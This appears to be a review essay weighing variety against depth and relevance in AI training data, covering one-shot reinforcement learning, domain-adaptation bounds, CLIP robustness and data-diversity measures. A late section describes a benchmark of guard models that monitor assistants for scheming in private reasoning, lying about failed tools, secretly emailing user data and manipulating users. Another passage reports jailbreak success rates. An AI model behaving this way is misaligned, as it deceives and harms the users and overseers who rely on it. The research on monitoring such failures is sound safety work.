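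Even in mathematics, one example isn't always enough. In *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* (2026), training on a full set raised a small Qwen model's average score from 37.8% to 49.6%, while training on one example raised it to 43.5%, about half the gain. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports a more favourable result: training on a single mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. The best results came from an artificial problem designed to combine several disciplines and a wider range of skills, so some variety was useful even within a single example.

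### Whether narrow training can add new abilities

If training only elicits abilities the model already has, a narrow set may be enough, but training on it can't add a skill that pre-training left out. The usual test is to let the untrained model try each problem many times. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all of them at least once in 64 attempts, but its success rate on a single attempt was 23.5%. Training had made existing solutions more reliable. The same study found that longer training could also modestly improve reasoning.

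Checking only final answers may understate those improvements, because a model given many attempts can reach a right answer through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By that measure, the trained model outperformed the untrained one at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

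Concentrated help can also enable a model to solve problems it has always failed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used large numbers of attempts to find problems slightly too hard for a model, then gave it a teacher's guidance on a few of them. Once the model sometimes succeeded, training could continue with ordinary reinforcement learning. This increased the share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts more consistently than standard RLVR did. It is probably the best evidence here that depth can extend a model's abilities, but the effort went into carefully chosen problems, and simply repeating problems the model always fails would not have worked.

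These experiments mostly used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading systems. A larger model may have more abilities to elicit, which would strengthen the case for small training sets. It would still be unclear what happens when a model lacks an ability.

### A target narrow enough to measure and defend

Concentrated testing measures safety much more precisely. Suppose a team makes 1,000 attacks on a model, all aimed at one kind of harm, and none succeeds. If the attacks are independent and typical of what real attackers would try, the team can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 0.3%. If the team had instead made ten attacks for each of 100 kinds of harm and none had succeeded, it could only be 95% confident that the rate for any given kind was below about 26%.

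Testing a narrow set in depth also lets the team see whether a repair worked. In 1,000 attacks on one kind of harm, a repair that cuts the success rate from 5% to 2% should reduce successful attacks from about 50 to 20, which is easy to notice. If the 1,000 attacks were spread evenly over 100 kinds, each would get only ten, the expected number of successes for that kind would fall from 0.5 to 0.2, and the team would learn almost nothing about it. Adding up the results for all 100 kinds would reveal a general improvement but could hide a serious weakness in one of them.

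Depth on a narrow set matters most when one kind of harm is far worse than the others. A developer might reasonably accept a chatbot that is sometimes rude if the effort saved goes into making sure it never helps anyone build a biological weapon. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters aimed mainly at weapons of mass destruction, are an example. With such a narrow target, the defender only has to foresee the ways a user might ask for one thing.

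There may still be a great many of those, and this is where the argument is weakest. The 0.3% figure applies only to attacks like the ones the team tried. The tests don't cover an attacker who invents a new disguise for the same request, even though that request still fits the defender's definition of the harm. The bound also fails if the attacker can do comparable damage in a way the defender left out.

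*LIMA* illustrates on a small scale how a model can learn to refuse a harmful request but miss the same intention in other words. Its training set had 13 examples of refusing, wholly or partly, a harmful or offensive request. Despite having so few examples, the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. But it responded safely to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. When one user complained about a neighbour's barking dog and asked what to slip into its food that would look natural, the model recommended a sedative and explained how to give it. Zhou and colleagues never meant 13 examples to be a serious defence, so this result is weak evidence of what a large effort on one kind of harm could achieve.

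### Variety at an earlier stage

The language models in these experiments had all learned from enormous and varied collections of text before they were fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, or on one, so only their fine-tuning was narrow. The robot hand that learned to turn a cube had no such pre-training, so its simulated environments had to supply all the variety. Much of the disagreement over whether to put variety or depth first is therefore about when in training variety is needed, and a developer can consistently want a broad pre-training set and a narrow fine-tuning set.

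Depth at an earlier stage of training matters too. Qwen2.5-Math could gain so much from one problem partly because its developers had already trained it heavily on mathematics. Wu and colleagues suggest that a developer can either strengthen a model in a subject before reinforcement learning, and then use little data and imperfect rewards, or devote most of the computing to reinforcement learning with carefully chosen problems and accurate rewards. To decide, they propose letting the model try each problem several times before training and checking how often at least one attempt succeeds. If it often does, a small set may be enough, and if it almost never does, the evidence from the logic puzzles favours a full training set.

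## The case that relevance matters more than variety

Supporters of relevance first ask how the situations a system will meet differ from those in training. If only the lighting will change, they want training images with many kinds of lighting and expect little benefit from a thousand new backgrounds. The object detectors of Tobin and colleagues fit this view, since extra objects in the training images prepared them for a crowded table and extra textures did not. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers trained between 2018 and 2022. Work from 2025 and 2026 has added better-controlled comparisons and new methods of choosing data.

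### Practice on one kind of noise

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with neural networks on distorted photographs. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and assigned it to one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. Networks trained on ordinary photographs did worse than people on nearly all of the twelve kinds of distortion. New networks trained on distorted pictures consistently did better than people on the exact distortion used in their training, but very badly on others.

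The most striking failure involved two kinds of noise that look much alike to people. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise adds a random amount to each pixel's brightness. A network trained on pictures with salt-and-pepper noise classified pictures with uniform noise no better than chance, which is one in 16. People don't seem to need such specific practice. Geirhos and colleagues point out that someone who has never seen a shower of confetti can still recognise objects through it.

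So a developer can't judge by eye whether two conditions are similar enough for training on one to help with the other. The result is also evidence against the idea that practice on one hard condition makes a network more robust in general. But it does little to settle whether relevance or variety matters more, because a supporter of variety would also have expected a network trained on a single distortion to fail.

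### A bound on error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the relevance argument a mathematical form. A developer has plenty of labelled data from a *source* domain and wants a classifier for a *target* domain, where labelled data are scarce. Their example is a spam filter trained on the email of existing users and then given to a new one. For every classifier h that the developer might choose,

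target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

(This leaves out a term for the error in estimating d from a limited sample.)

The source error is the share of mistakes h makes on the existing users' email, and ordinary training reduces it.

The distance d between the two domains depends on how often pairs of the available classifiers disagree with each other. Each pair has one disagreement rate on source examples and another on target examples, and the largest gap between these two rates, over all possible pairs, is ½d. For example, if two spam filters disagree on 5% of the existing users' email and 40% of the new user's, then ½d is at least 0.35. The existing email gives the developer little reason to prefer one filter to the other, even though the new user will notice the difference. Changes in the email that never affect any filter's decision add nothing to d, so it suits the relevance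 position better than a general measure of how different two datasets look.

The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that a single classifier can achieve on the two domains. If everyone else wants to read newsletters that the new user considers spam, no single filter can satisfy them all. Then λ is large, and more email from the existing users won't produce a good filter for the new user.

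A developer can estimate the distance without task labels by training another classifier to tell source examples from target examples. With equal numbers of examples from each, an error rate of e gives an estimate of 1 − 2e for ½d. A classifier that is wrong 30% of the time gives 0.4, and one that is wrong half the time, which is no better than guessing, gives 0. The true value may be higher, because this test covers fewer kinds of difference than the bound does.

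Now suppose there are several sources. One version of the bound adds up a penalty for each source j,

αⱼ(dⱼ + 2λⱼ)

where αⱼ is the source's share of the training weight, dⱼ is its distance from the target, and λⱼ is the error of the best joint classifier for that source and the target. There is also a term for sampling error. If the total number of examples is fixed and each counts equally, the sampling term depends only on that total, so replacing half the examples with data from a second source doesn't reduce it. If dⱼ + 2λⱼ is 0.2 for the first source and 0.8 for the second, an even mixture raises the total penalty from 0.2 to 0.5, with nothing gained in return. If the second source brings additional examples instead, the sampling term shrinks, and the addition may be worth its penalty.

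Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on a classifier that sorted Amazon reviews into positive and negative. The target was reviews of clothing, and the sources were reviews of other products, such as books and kitchenware. Training on more distant sources led to more errors on clothing. Once there are enough labelled target data, the bound is lowest when the developer ignores the source data, even if their supply is unlimited. With values close to those of the review problem, the threshold is about 3,130 labelled target examples.

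The theory gives an upper limit on the error, and a higher limit doesn't necessarily mean more errors. For books and DVDs, the distance term alone was well above one half, the error rate of guessing. The theory is more useful for predicting whether error rises or falls as distance and the amount of data change than for estimating the size of any of these quantities.

### Measuring robustness apart from accuracy

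Researchers who compare training sets often report effective robustness, to avoid mistaking a generally accurate model for a robust one. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, define it as

accuracy on the shifted data − β(accuracy on the original data)

Here β is a curve fitted to many ordinary models, which gives the shifted accuracy one would expect from a model's original accuracy.

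The original data are usually ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. ImageNetV2 is a later test set, made by trying to repeat the process that produced ImageNet's. Most models trained on ImageNet score about 12 percentage points lower on ImageNetV2, while OpenAI's CLIP models score about 6 points lower. For example, an ordinary model that scores 75% on ImageNet would score 63% on ImageNetV2. A CLIP model with the same ImageNet score would get 69%, which is 6 points more than that score predicts, so its effective robustness is 6 points. An ordinary model that scores 81% on ImageNet would also get 69% on ImageNetV2, if the usual drop is still 12 points at that level, but its effective robustness is zero because its ImageNet score predicts that result.

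Effective robustness is useful in this debate because it mostly removes the effect of the amount of data. Earlier studies found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. However, the measure can also make a bad model look good. A classifier that guesses at random loses no accuracy under a shift, and Fang and colleagues found that some changes to CLIP's instructions raised its effective robustness only by making it less accurate. The two models that scored 69% would serve users equally well.

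### Where CLIP's robustness came from

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on 400 million images and their captions. Its *contrastive* loss rewards the model for matching each image with its own caption rather than with others. To classify a picture, the model compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. Its accuracy held up under natural shifts in the data, where years of work on other methods had made little progress. This robustness had several possible causes.

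The size of the training set was unlikely to explain the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP models, given the earlier results on random subsets. To test whether the captions were responsible, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet pictures from Flickr. They trained a CLIP model on the pictures with this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same pictures with category labels. The two were about equally robust, and both were much less robust than OpenAI's models. Starting the CLIP training with OpenAI's already trained text component raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

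They also ran the reverse test, using a collection of 15 million captioned Flickr photographs on which CLIP does become more robust. They trained a model on the images alone, then trained it to classify images using the 11% whose captions named exactly one ImageNet category. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP, and its effective robustness was similar. So a model could get nearly all the benefit with very little use of language.

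The contrastive loss and the classification phrases also failed to explain the robustness. Several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet showed little or no effective robustness, and over a hundred variations of the phrases gave no real improvement. That left the training distribution as the main cause.

Fang and colleagues attribute the gain to a more diverse distribution, but their experiments don't establish that diversity was the cause. The two image collections they compared differed in content as well as variety. The source website can't fully explain the gain, since much of ImageNet also came from Flickr. But the larger collection may have had more pictures like those in the tests, which would support the case for relevance.

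### Six sources and their mixtures

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) compared more collections and also mixed them. They trained CLIP models on image-caption pairs from six sources: Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia, the stock-photo company Shutterstock, and two general collections of web pages, LAION and Conceptual Captions. Each source supplied 5 to 15 million pairs. They then measured effective robustness on four shifted versions of ImageNet.

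No source was best on every test set. Shutterstock did best on sketches, while Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were well ahead of the others on artistic renditions such as paintings and sculptures. On ImageNetV2, all six sources followed the same trend.

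Relevance seems to explain this pattern. Several of the paper's example Shutterstock captions are for vector drawings, and the Reddit collection is mostly photographs. But Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether resemblance to the test images caused the differences, and some sources may have been better for other reasons, such as more informative captions.

The results for mixed datasets are harder to reconcile with the view that variety matters most. With the total fixed at 15 million pairs, a model trained on equal parts of Flickr and LAION was less robust than one trained on the better source for a given shift, and more robust than one trained on the worse. Changing the proportions moved the result smoothly from one source's trend to the other's. Training on all the data from both sources, about 30 million pairs, kept the result on the mixture's trend. A model trained on an equal mixture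 of all six sources was less robust on every shift than one trained on the best single source for that shift.

A simplified model of two-class problems gives the same result. Training on each source produces a linear classifier, whose robustness depends on how closely its direction agrees with the directions that suit the original and shifted tests. Pooling two sources averages their classifiers' directions, so the pooled classifier's robustness must fall between those of the two separate classifiers. Nguyen and colleagues also trained separate models on each source and averaged their outputs, which gave nearly the same trend as training one model on the mixture. The mixed model seems to have learned a compromise between the sources, and nothing that depended on having both.

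They recommend testing each source separately, on several kinds of distribution shift, and taking more data from the better ones. Sampling at random from every available source did not improve the training set.

This is limited evidence against variety, for two reasons. First, none of the six sources is as narrow as data from one hospital or one simulator. The Reddit pairs alone came from 350 discussion forums, so the experiment tested the value of adding more websites to data that were already quite varied. Second, the models were small. Nguyen and colleagues argue that effective robustness hardly depends on scale, but they lacked the resources to check this at the size of the original CLIP.

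### Mixtures built for the purpose

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) controlled their training mixtures much more closely. They based every training set on natural photographs and added captioned pictures in other styles (clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick doodles), keeping the total sizes comparable. They then tested the models on one style at a time, always with the same group of objects.

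Variety helped with sketches. A model trained almost entirely on photographs identified 19.5% of the sketched objects. Adding the four other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%. A model that had also trained on sketches of the tested objects reached 44.3%. The other styles therefore provided a bit over two-fifths of the available improvement, and the rest required sketches of the tested objects.

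When Kempf and colleagues added the styles one after another, some brought large gains, others did little, and a few slightly reduced accuracy. Variety barely helped with doodles. One model trained on every object in the other styles but on doodles of only some objects. It identified 50.7% of doodles of those objects, but only 1.7% of doodles of the rest. An analysis of the model's internal components suggested that it processed doodles more separately than it processed the other styles, so what it learned from paintings of dogs did little to help it recognize doodles of dogs.

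Adding training pictures that look most like the test can even reduce accuracy. When the researchers added sketches of some objects to the varied training set, accuracy on sketches of *other* objects fell from 30.1% to 28.1%. They suspected that the model had learned to assume that any sketch must show one of the objects it had already seen sketched. When they replaced these sketches with sketches of things that were not possible answers in the test, accuracy rose to 36.9%. Training on sketches therefore helped when the sketches did not favour certain answers, which contradicts a simple version of the view that relevance is what matters.

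Two earlier experiments that Kempf and colleagues discuss also suggest that training images can be relevant without closely resembling the test images. In one, removing the images most similar to the test images from a large training set lowered performance only slightly. In the other, keeping only natural photographs in the training set removed most of CLIP's advantage over models trained on ImageNet. So a model may not need near-copies of the test images if it has seen enough images of related kinds.

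### Choosing data for a purpose

Developers can select training examples from billions of captioned images on the web. If they know the target domain, this can greatly reduce the amount of training needed. *CHIPS* (2025) selected data for adapting CLIP to medicine. On 17 medical tests, training on the selected 30% of the data matched training on all of it, and training on the selected 10% did better than training on half of it. Accuracy on 31 general tests fell, though by less than with competing selection methods. The method needs validation data from the target domain.

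Other filters select informative or accurately captioned examples, regardless of how the model will be used. One filter in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) keeps image-caption pairs whose text is unusually informative compared with the rest of the pool. Training on a quarter of the data, chosen by this and similar measures, gave 5 to 8 points more accuracy on ImageNet than training on the unfiltered pool, but the average over 38 tasks was almost the same, so the gain evidently did not extend to most of them. The new measure also failed to beat CLIPScore, an established filter that measures how well each caption fits its image.

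Better filtering tends to help under shift, but perhaps only because it makes models more accurate overall. *Filter Like You Test* (2025) compares published filters on the same pool of 119 million examples. Replacing the NegCLIPLoss filter with DFN raised ImageNet accuracy from 33.3% to 36.7% and accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet from 27.3% to 30.3%. Shifted accuracy usually rises with original accuracy, so these figures alone are not evidence of greater effective robustness.

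Data can also be relevant to a particular skill. *What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) describes a way to choose data that should teach a model how the parts of a description fit together. The method first keeps the 70% of image-caption pairs that match best. It then swaps phrases in the captions and favours pairs where the swap most changes how well the caption matches the image, until half of the original collection is left. The developer decides in advance which weakness matters and chooses data to address it.

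### When nobody knows what is coming

Defenders of variety can reply that a developer knows which source is most relevant only after learning what the shift will be. In the experiment with six sources, the equal mixture did worse than Shutterstock on sketches and worse than Reddit on unusual views of objects, but a developer who had to choose one source beforehand could not have picked both. For that developer, the right comparison is between the mixture and a single source chosen without knowing the shift, across all the shifts that might occur.

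Suppose source A gives 10 points of effective robustness on one shift and 2 on another, and source B gives the reverse. If an even mixture falls exactly halfway between them, it gives 6 points on each shift.

| Training data | Shift 1 | Shift 2 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 10 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Source B | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Half of each | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the two shifts are equally likely, all three choices have the same average. The mixture works as insurance: it prevents the bad result and gives up the very good one. If the developer thinks the first shift has an 80% chance, source A is worth 8.4 points on average and the mixture is still worth 6. Even partial knowledge of the future can therefore favour specialising, unless a bad failure costs much more than a good result gains. (In the earlier example of readings from several hospitals, spreading did lower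 the average error, because squaring the errors makes large ones count for more.)

The calculation assumes that a mixture always performs somewhere between its worst and best components. Nguyen and colleagues found this for their sources, but it need not hold for others. The argument for mixing would be stronger if a mixture could outperform its best component.

Sometimes the most relevant training data is a mixture. A second version of the bound by Ben-David and colleagues measures the distance from the target to the mixture as a whole, which can be smaller than the distance to any one source. If a shop sells books and kitchenware in equal amounts, a mix of book and kitchenware reviews will resemble its customers' reviews more closely than either kind alone. A chatbot with millions of users similarly has a mixed target, so the dispute there is about the proportions of the mixture.

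Developers also rarely start with no information. They can estimate distances from unlabelled examples, so a short trial with real users could show which sources are closest before the main training begins. This works as long as later users resemble those in the trial. It helps much less against an attacker, who can study the finished system and choose the shift deliberately. In the table, a developer facing an attacker would get 2 points after relying on one source and 6 after mixing them.

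## Does a varied mixture exceed the sum of its sources?

A mixture of training data can help in an unfamiliar situation for two reasons. One source may happen to resemble that situation, in which case the relevance-first position explains the gain, and a developer who had known which source it was could have used more of it and less of everything else. Alternatively, training on many sources together may teach a model something it would not have learned from any of them separately, which would be a reason to want variety for its own sake. The CLIP mixtures of Nguyen and colleagues showed no sign of this second effect, since models trained on them always performed between those trained on the best and worst sources alone.

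Even if a mixture outperforms each of its sources, combining them may not have taught the filter anything extra. Suppose a filter trained on scams catches 40 of 100 harmful messages of a new kind, and a filter trained on threats catches 30, including 10 that the first also catches. Together they catch 60. A single filter trained on both scams and threats might catch 50, which is more than either filter alone but fewer than the two run side by side. Only a score above 60 suggests that the filter learned something extra from the combination.

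### A threshold in the number of tasks

The clearest example of such an extra comes from Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick up a task from examples in the input. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The model saw up to 16 examples, each consisting of a random input x and a target

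y = w·x + noise of variance 0.25

and had to predict each target from the examples before it. The training set contained M different tasks, drawn at random from a normal distribution. The researchers kept the total at 128 million sequences of examples, so a larger M meant fewer sequences per task. They then tested the model on its training tasks, with fresh examples, and on new tasks from the same normal distribution.

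In this setting it is possible to calculate the best predictor exactly. If the M training tasks are the only ones that can occur, the best estimate of w is a weighted average of them:

p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p_M w_M, with each pᵢ proportional to exp(−Sᵢ / 2σ²)

Here Sᵢ is the total squared error that task i would have made on the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. If w can be any draw from the normal distribution, the best estimate is *ridge regression*:

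(XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X contains the example inputs, one per row, y contains their targets, and I is the identity matrix. This is an ordinary least-squares fit with a slight pull towards zero, and it does not use a list of known tasks.

The two estimates can be far apart. Suppose each task is a single number, the training tasks are −1 and 0.5, and the new task is 1.5. After one noise-free example with x = 1 and y = 1.5, the squared errors of the two training tasks are 6.25 and 1. The first method puts almost all the weight on the second task, so it estimates 0.5. Ridge regression estimates 1.5/1.25 = 1.2. After 16 such examples, ridge regression estimates 1.48 and the first method still estimates 0.5.

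The first method approximates what relevance alone can achieve, because it does well on a new task only if the known tasks, or some average of them, come close to it. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's results closely matched this method's, so it was excellent on the training tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks, its results moved towards those of ridge regression. At 32,768 tasks, it did about as well as ridge regression even on new tasks halfway between two training tasks, while the first method, using the same tasks, was still much worse. The transformer also beat a version of the first method that allowed for tasks near the known ones. Having a similar task in the training set therefore can't explain its success.

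Raventós and colleagues located the threshold by adding more sequences without adding tasks. With 16,384 tasks or fewer, the extra sequences moved the model towards the first method and made it worse on new tasks, except with very few tasks, where it already matched that method. With 32,768 tasks or more, the extra sequences helped by moving the model closer to ridge regression. This may be why studies with different amounts of variety disagree about the value of more data.

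It is less clear why the transformer finds the general method at all. Above the threshold, the first method would still have a lower error on the training tasks, so training does not reach the best available solution to the training problem. Too little training does not seem to be the reason, since training a smaller transformer four times as long did not change its threshold. The smaller transformer's threshold was lower, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, which fits the idea that a network with more room to memorise needs more variety before it generalises. Penalising large weights also lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse.

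The number of tasks needed only roughly doubled each time the tasks became more complex, from 8 numbers per task to 16 and then 32, even though the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. If language behaves at all similarly, a training set might need to sample only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks.

But the new tasks were new only in a limited sense, because they came from the same normal distribution as the training tasks and were all linear. Variety taught the model a general method for that one population of tasks, and nothing here suggests that the method would work on nonlinear tasks. The researchers also point out that nobody knows how to divide a large body of text into tasks and count them.

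### Guard models trained separately and together

Nobody can specify the full range of safety failures, so a test of the same idea has to hold out whole kinds of failure. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to guard models, separate classifiers that flag unsafe conversations. Existing guard models have already seen examples of most known failures, so the researchers trained their own on about 85,000 labelled conversations that left out seven kinds of failure, and used those seven as tests. They call the benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

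Some of the seven kinds need explaining. In the *missing tools* set, the assistant lies about a software tool that failed or never existed. In *hidden tool use*, it secretly does something the user did not ask for, such as emailing the user's data to a stranger. In *scheming*, it plans in its private reasoning to harm the user without being noticed, then gives a friendly answer. In *controlling*, it nudges the user towards harmful choices.

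The researchers set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations and measured *recall*, the share of unsafe conversations it flagged. A guard built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, had a recall of 90.8% on failures like those in its training data and averaged 31.3% on the seven kinds missing from that data.

Adding one of the missing kinds to the training data often improved recall on another, especially when the two were alike. Examples of hidden tool use, for instance, raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%. This is what the relevance-first position predicts. To find out whether variety did anything more, Feng and colleagues compared two arrangements for each kind of failure:

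- *Union*: they trained six guards, each with one of the other six kinds added to its training data, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six flagged it.
- *All-but-one*: they trained a single guard with all six other kinds added together.

If one of the six kinds closely resembles the test, the guard trained on it will catch many of the test conversations, and the union will include them. Resemblance to a single kind can therefore raise both figures. A clearly higher score for the all-but-one guard suggests that it learned something from the combination. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

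| Failure in the test | No kinds added | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |

Training on the kinds together brought a large additional gain for scheming and hidden tool use, and little or none for the other five. The scheming result is more reliable because it appeared in all six guards, which were built on different models, with gains of 5 to 34 points over the union. For hidden tool use, the three Gemma guards gained 15 to 17 points, while the three Qwen guards ranged from a gain of about one point to a loss of three.

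The comparison is somewhat biased against the varied mixture, because the union has six chances to catch each failure. If each of its guards flags a different 1% of safe conversations, the six together raise false alarms on 6% of them. That difference matters because allowing more false alarms can raise recall substantially. Letting the original guard flag 2% of safe conversations instead of 1% raised its average recall from 38.8% to 44.1% across the seven missing kinds of failure and the failures like those in its training data. The small losses in the table are therefore weak evidence that mixing does harm, and the gain on scheming may be an underestimate.

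There is also a bias the other way, since part of the gain could come from the amount of added data. Going by the sizes of the test sets, the all-but-one guard for scheming had about 9,200 added examples, while each separate guard had between about 600 and 2,200. A stricter test would keep the total the same by giving the combined guard fewer examples of each kind.

Feng and colleagues don't explain why scheming in particular benefited. A scheming conversation may combine features that the other sets contain separately, such as deceit about what the assistant is doing and advice meant to hurt the user. A guard trained on only one of these might miss the combination. Leaving out the other sets two at a time would show which of them matter.

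They conclude that developers should not rely on varied data alone, and propose adding detectors that flag conversations unlike the training data. One detector measures how improbable the text is to a model trained on safe conversations, and the other measures how far the guard's internal activity is from its usual pattern. Adding both to the original guard raised its average recall on the seven missing kinds from 31.3% to 39.2%, without any examples of the new failures. The all-but-one guards averaged 51.8%, but training them required examples of six other kinds of failure.

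The detectors also react to harmless conversations that are unfamiliar. With both detectors, the guard flagged 97.8% of safe conversations that the researchers had translated into Swahili. With only the second detector, it flagged 98.4%, and adding 20 Swahili conversations to that detector's training data cut this to 7.6%. A small amount of relevant data fixed most of this problem, but someone had to notice it first.

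### Measuring the variety of a dataset

Tasks and kinds of failure are easy to count, but a collection of mathematics problems doesn't come divided into kinds, so researchers need some other way to measure its variety. *From Macro to Micro* (Li, Li and colleagues) lists several common measures, including the number of different word sequences divided by the total number, how evenly a dataset uses different words, and the average distance between its texts' *embeddings* (lists of numbers that represent meaning). None of these measures accounts for what a model would learn from the data.

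Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, propose a measure that does. It uses the *gradient* of a model's loss on an example, which gives the direction in which training on that example would push the model's parameters. A small training step on one example reduces the loss on another roughly in proportion to the dot product of their gradients. Two examples with similar gradients therefore teach similar things, however different they look. If nobody knows what the test will be, a training set whose gradients point in many directions has a better chance of containing something useful for it. The measure, called *G-Vendi*, takes four steps:

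1. Run each training example through a small ready-made model (half a billion parameters) and compute the gradient of its loss on the answer.
2. Scale each gradient to length 1 and compress it to 1,024 numbers by random projection, which approximately preserves the dot products.
3. For n examples, build an n × n table K whose entry for examples i and j is gᵢ·gⱼ/n, where g is the compressed gradient.
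4. Find the eigenvalues λ of K, which are the shares of the total that lie along each independent direction, and compute exp(−Σ λ log λ).

The result is the effective number of different examples. Four examples with identical gradients score 1, and four with gradients at right angles to one another score 4. If three gradients are identical and the fourth is at right angles to them, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25 and the score is about 1.75.

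To test the measure, Jung and colleagues had a language model write 1.5 million mathematics problems with solutions and 1.5 million exercises in judging whether one statement follows from another. They drew 300 training sets of fixed sizes from these pools. Random draws would all have been about equally varied, so they made some sets more uniform and others more diverse. They fine-tuned a model on each set and tested it on seven benchmarks that differed from the examples used to generate the data.

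Among sets of the same size, the rank correlation between G-Vendi and out-of-distribution performance was 0.90 for mathematics and 0.89 for the language exercises. A value of 1 would mean that the more varied of two sets always produced the better model. The same formula applied to embeddings gave correlations of 0.75 and 0.84. In mathematics, training on 10,000 varied problems often led to better out-of-distribution performance than training on 100,000 less varied ones. On in-distribution tests, the amount of data mattered more.

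In a second experiment, variety in solution methods evidently helped a great deal, and variety in characters and topics could not replace it. The researchers generated two sets of 100,000 mathematics problems by giving a language model example problems and a *persona*, a short description of an imaginary person. The first set used 10,000 example problems and 100 personas, and the second used 100 example problems and 10,000 personas. Models trained on 50,000 problems from the first set averaged 63.5 on the out-of-distribution tests, compared with 42.1 for the second. The second set scored slightly higher on the embedding measure of variety, but the first scored much higher on G-Vendi.

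Even a correlation of 0.9 doesn't show that a mixture exceeds the sum of its parts. Suppose each of the seven benchmarks depends on one type of problem, and practice on that type improves only that benchmark. Training on all seven types would still produce a higher average score than training on two, and G-Vendi would predict performance well, even though each gain came from a single type of problem. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to compare the varied sets with equally large sets chosen for each benchmark. They leave the question of relevance to a particular target for future work. They also warn that the correlation depends on careful control of data quality, so a developer can't use G-Vendi alone to choose between datasets from different sources.

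One method for generating new data gives more direct evidence that adding variety causes improvement. It groups the existing problems by gradient, generates new ones, and keeps only those that fall into sparsely filled groups. Performance levelled off at around 50,000 to 100,000 problems with ordinary generation or with personas, but kept rising with this method. In the language exercises, training on 515,000 examples made this way gave an average accuracy of 74.3% on out-of-distribution tests, compared with 66.2% for a combination of three established datasets almost twice as large. Still, filling gaps in a training set may work only because some of the added examples cover what the tests require.

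The kind of variety that helps can also differ between prompts and answers. Li and colleagues built fine-tuning sets of fixed size from 117,000 prompts, with answers written by one language model, and varied their diversity in six ways. More varied topics helped in both prompts and answers. More varied vocabulary in the answers helped most. With 30,000 examples, the fitted score was about 10 points higher for the most varied set than for the least varied, on a scale where 50 means equal to a baseline model. More varied vocabulary in the prompts lowered the score by about 2 to 5 points, depending on the size of the set. The researchers had expected answers to matter more, because fine-tuning trains a model to produce the answers and not the prompts. But the model that wrote the training answers also judged the results, and it may have favoured answers that resembled its own.

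### More models or more benchmarks

In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) compared two kinds of variety. They trained a small network to predict whether an AI agent's attempt at a task would succeed, based on the record of the agent's actions and their results. For each new task, the network received four successful and four failed attempts as a reference. They scored the network by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random successful attempt above a random failed one, so guessing gives 0.5.

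The records came from three language models working on three benchmarks in customer service, function calling (choosing and using the right software functions) and medical diagnosis. The researchers left out one model or one benchmark and trained the network on one or both of the others, always for 10,000 rounds. All the test tasks were new to the network.

| Left out of training | Trained on one other | Trained on both others |
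|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.768 or 0.776 | 0.801 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.814 or 0.820 | 0.868 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.763 or 0.826 | 0.837 |
| Customer service | 0.763 or 0.796 | 0.816 |
| Function calling | 0.745 or 0.777 | 0.763 |
| Medical diagnosis | 0.617 or 0.619 | 0.623 |

Adding a second model to the training data raised the score on the left-out test model from 0.795 to 0.835, averaged over the three models. Training that included the test model gave about 0.86, so the second model provided more than half of the available improvement. In every case, training on two models worked better than training on the better of the two alone. The study has no equivalent of the union test, though, so combining the predictions of two separate networks might have done as well.

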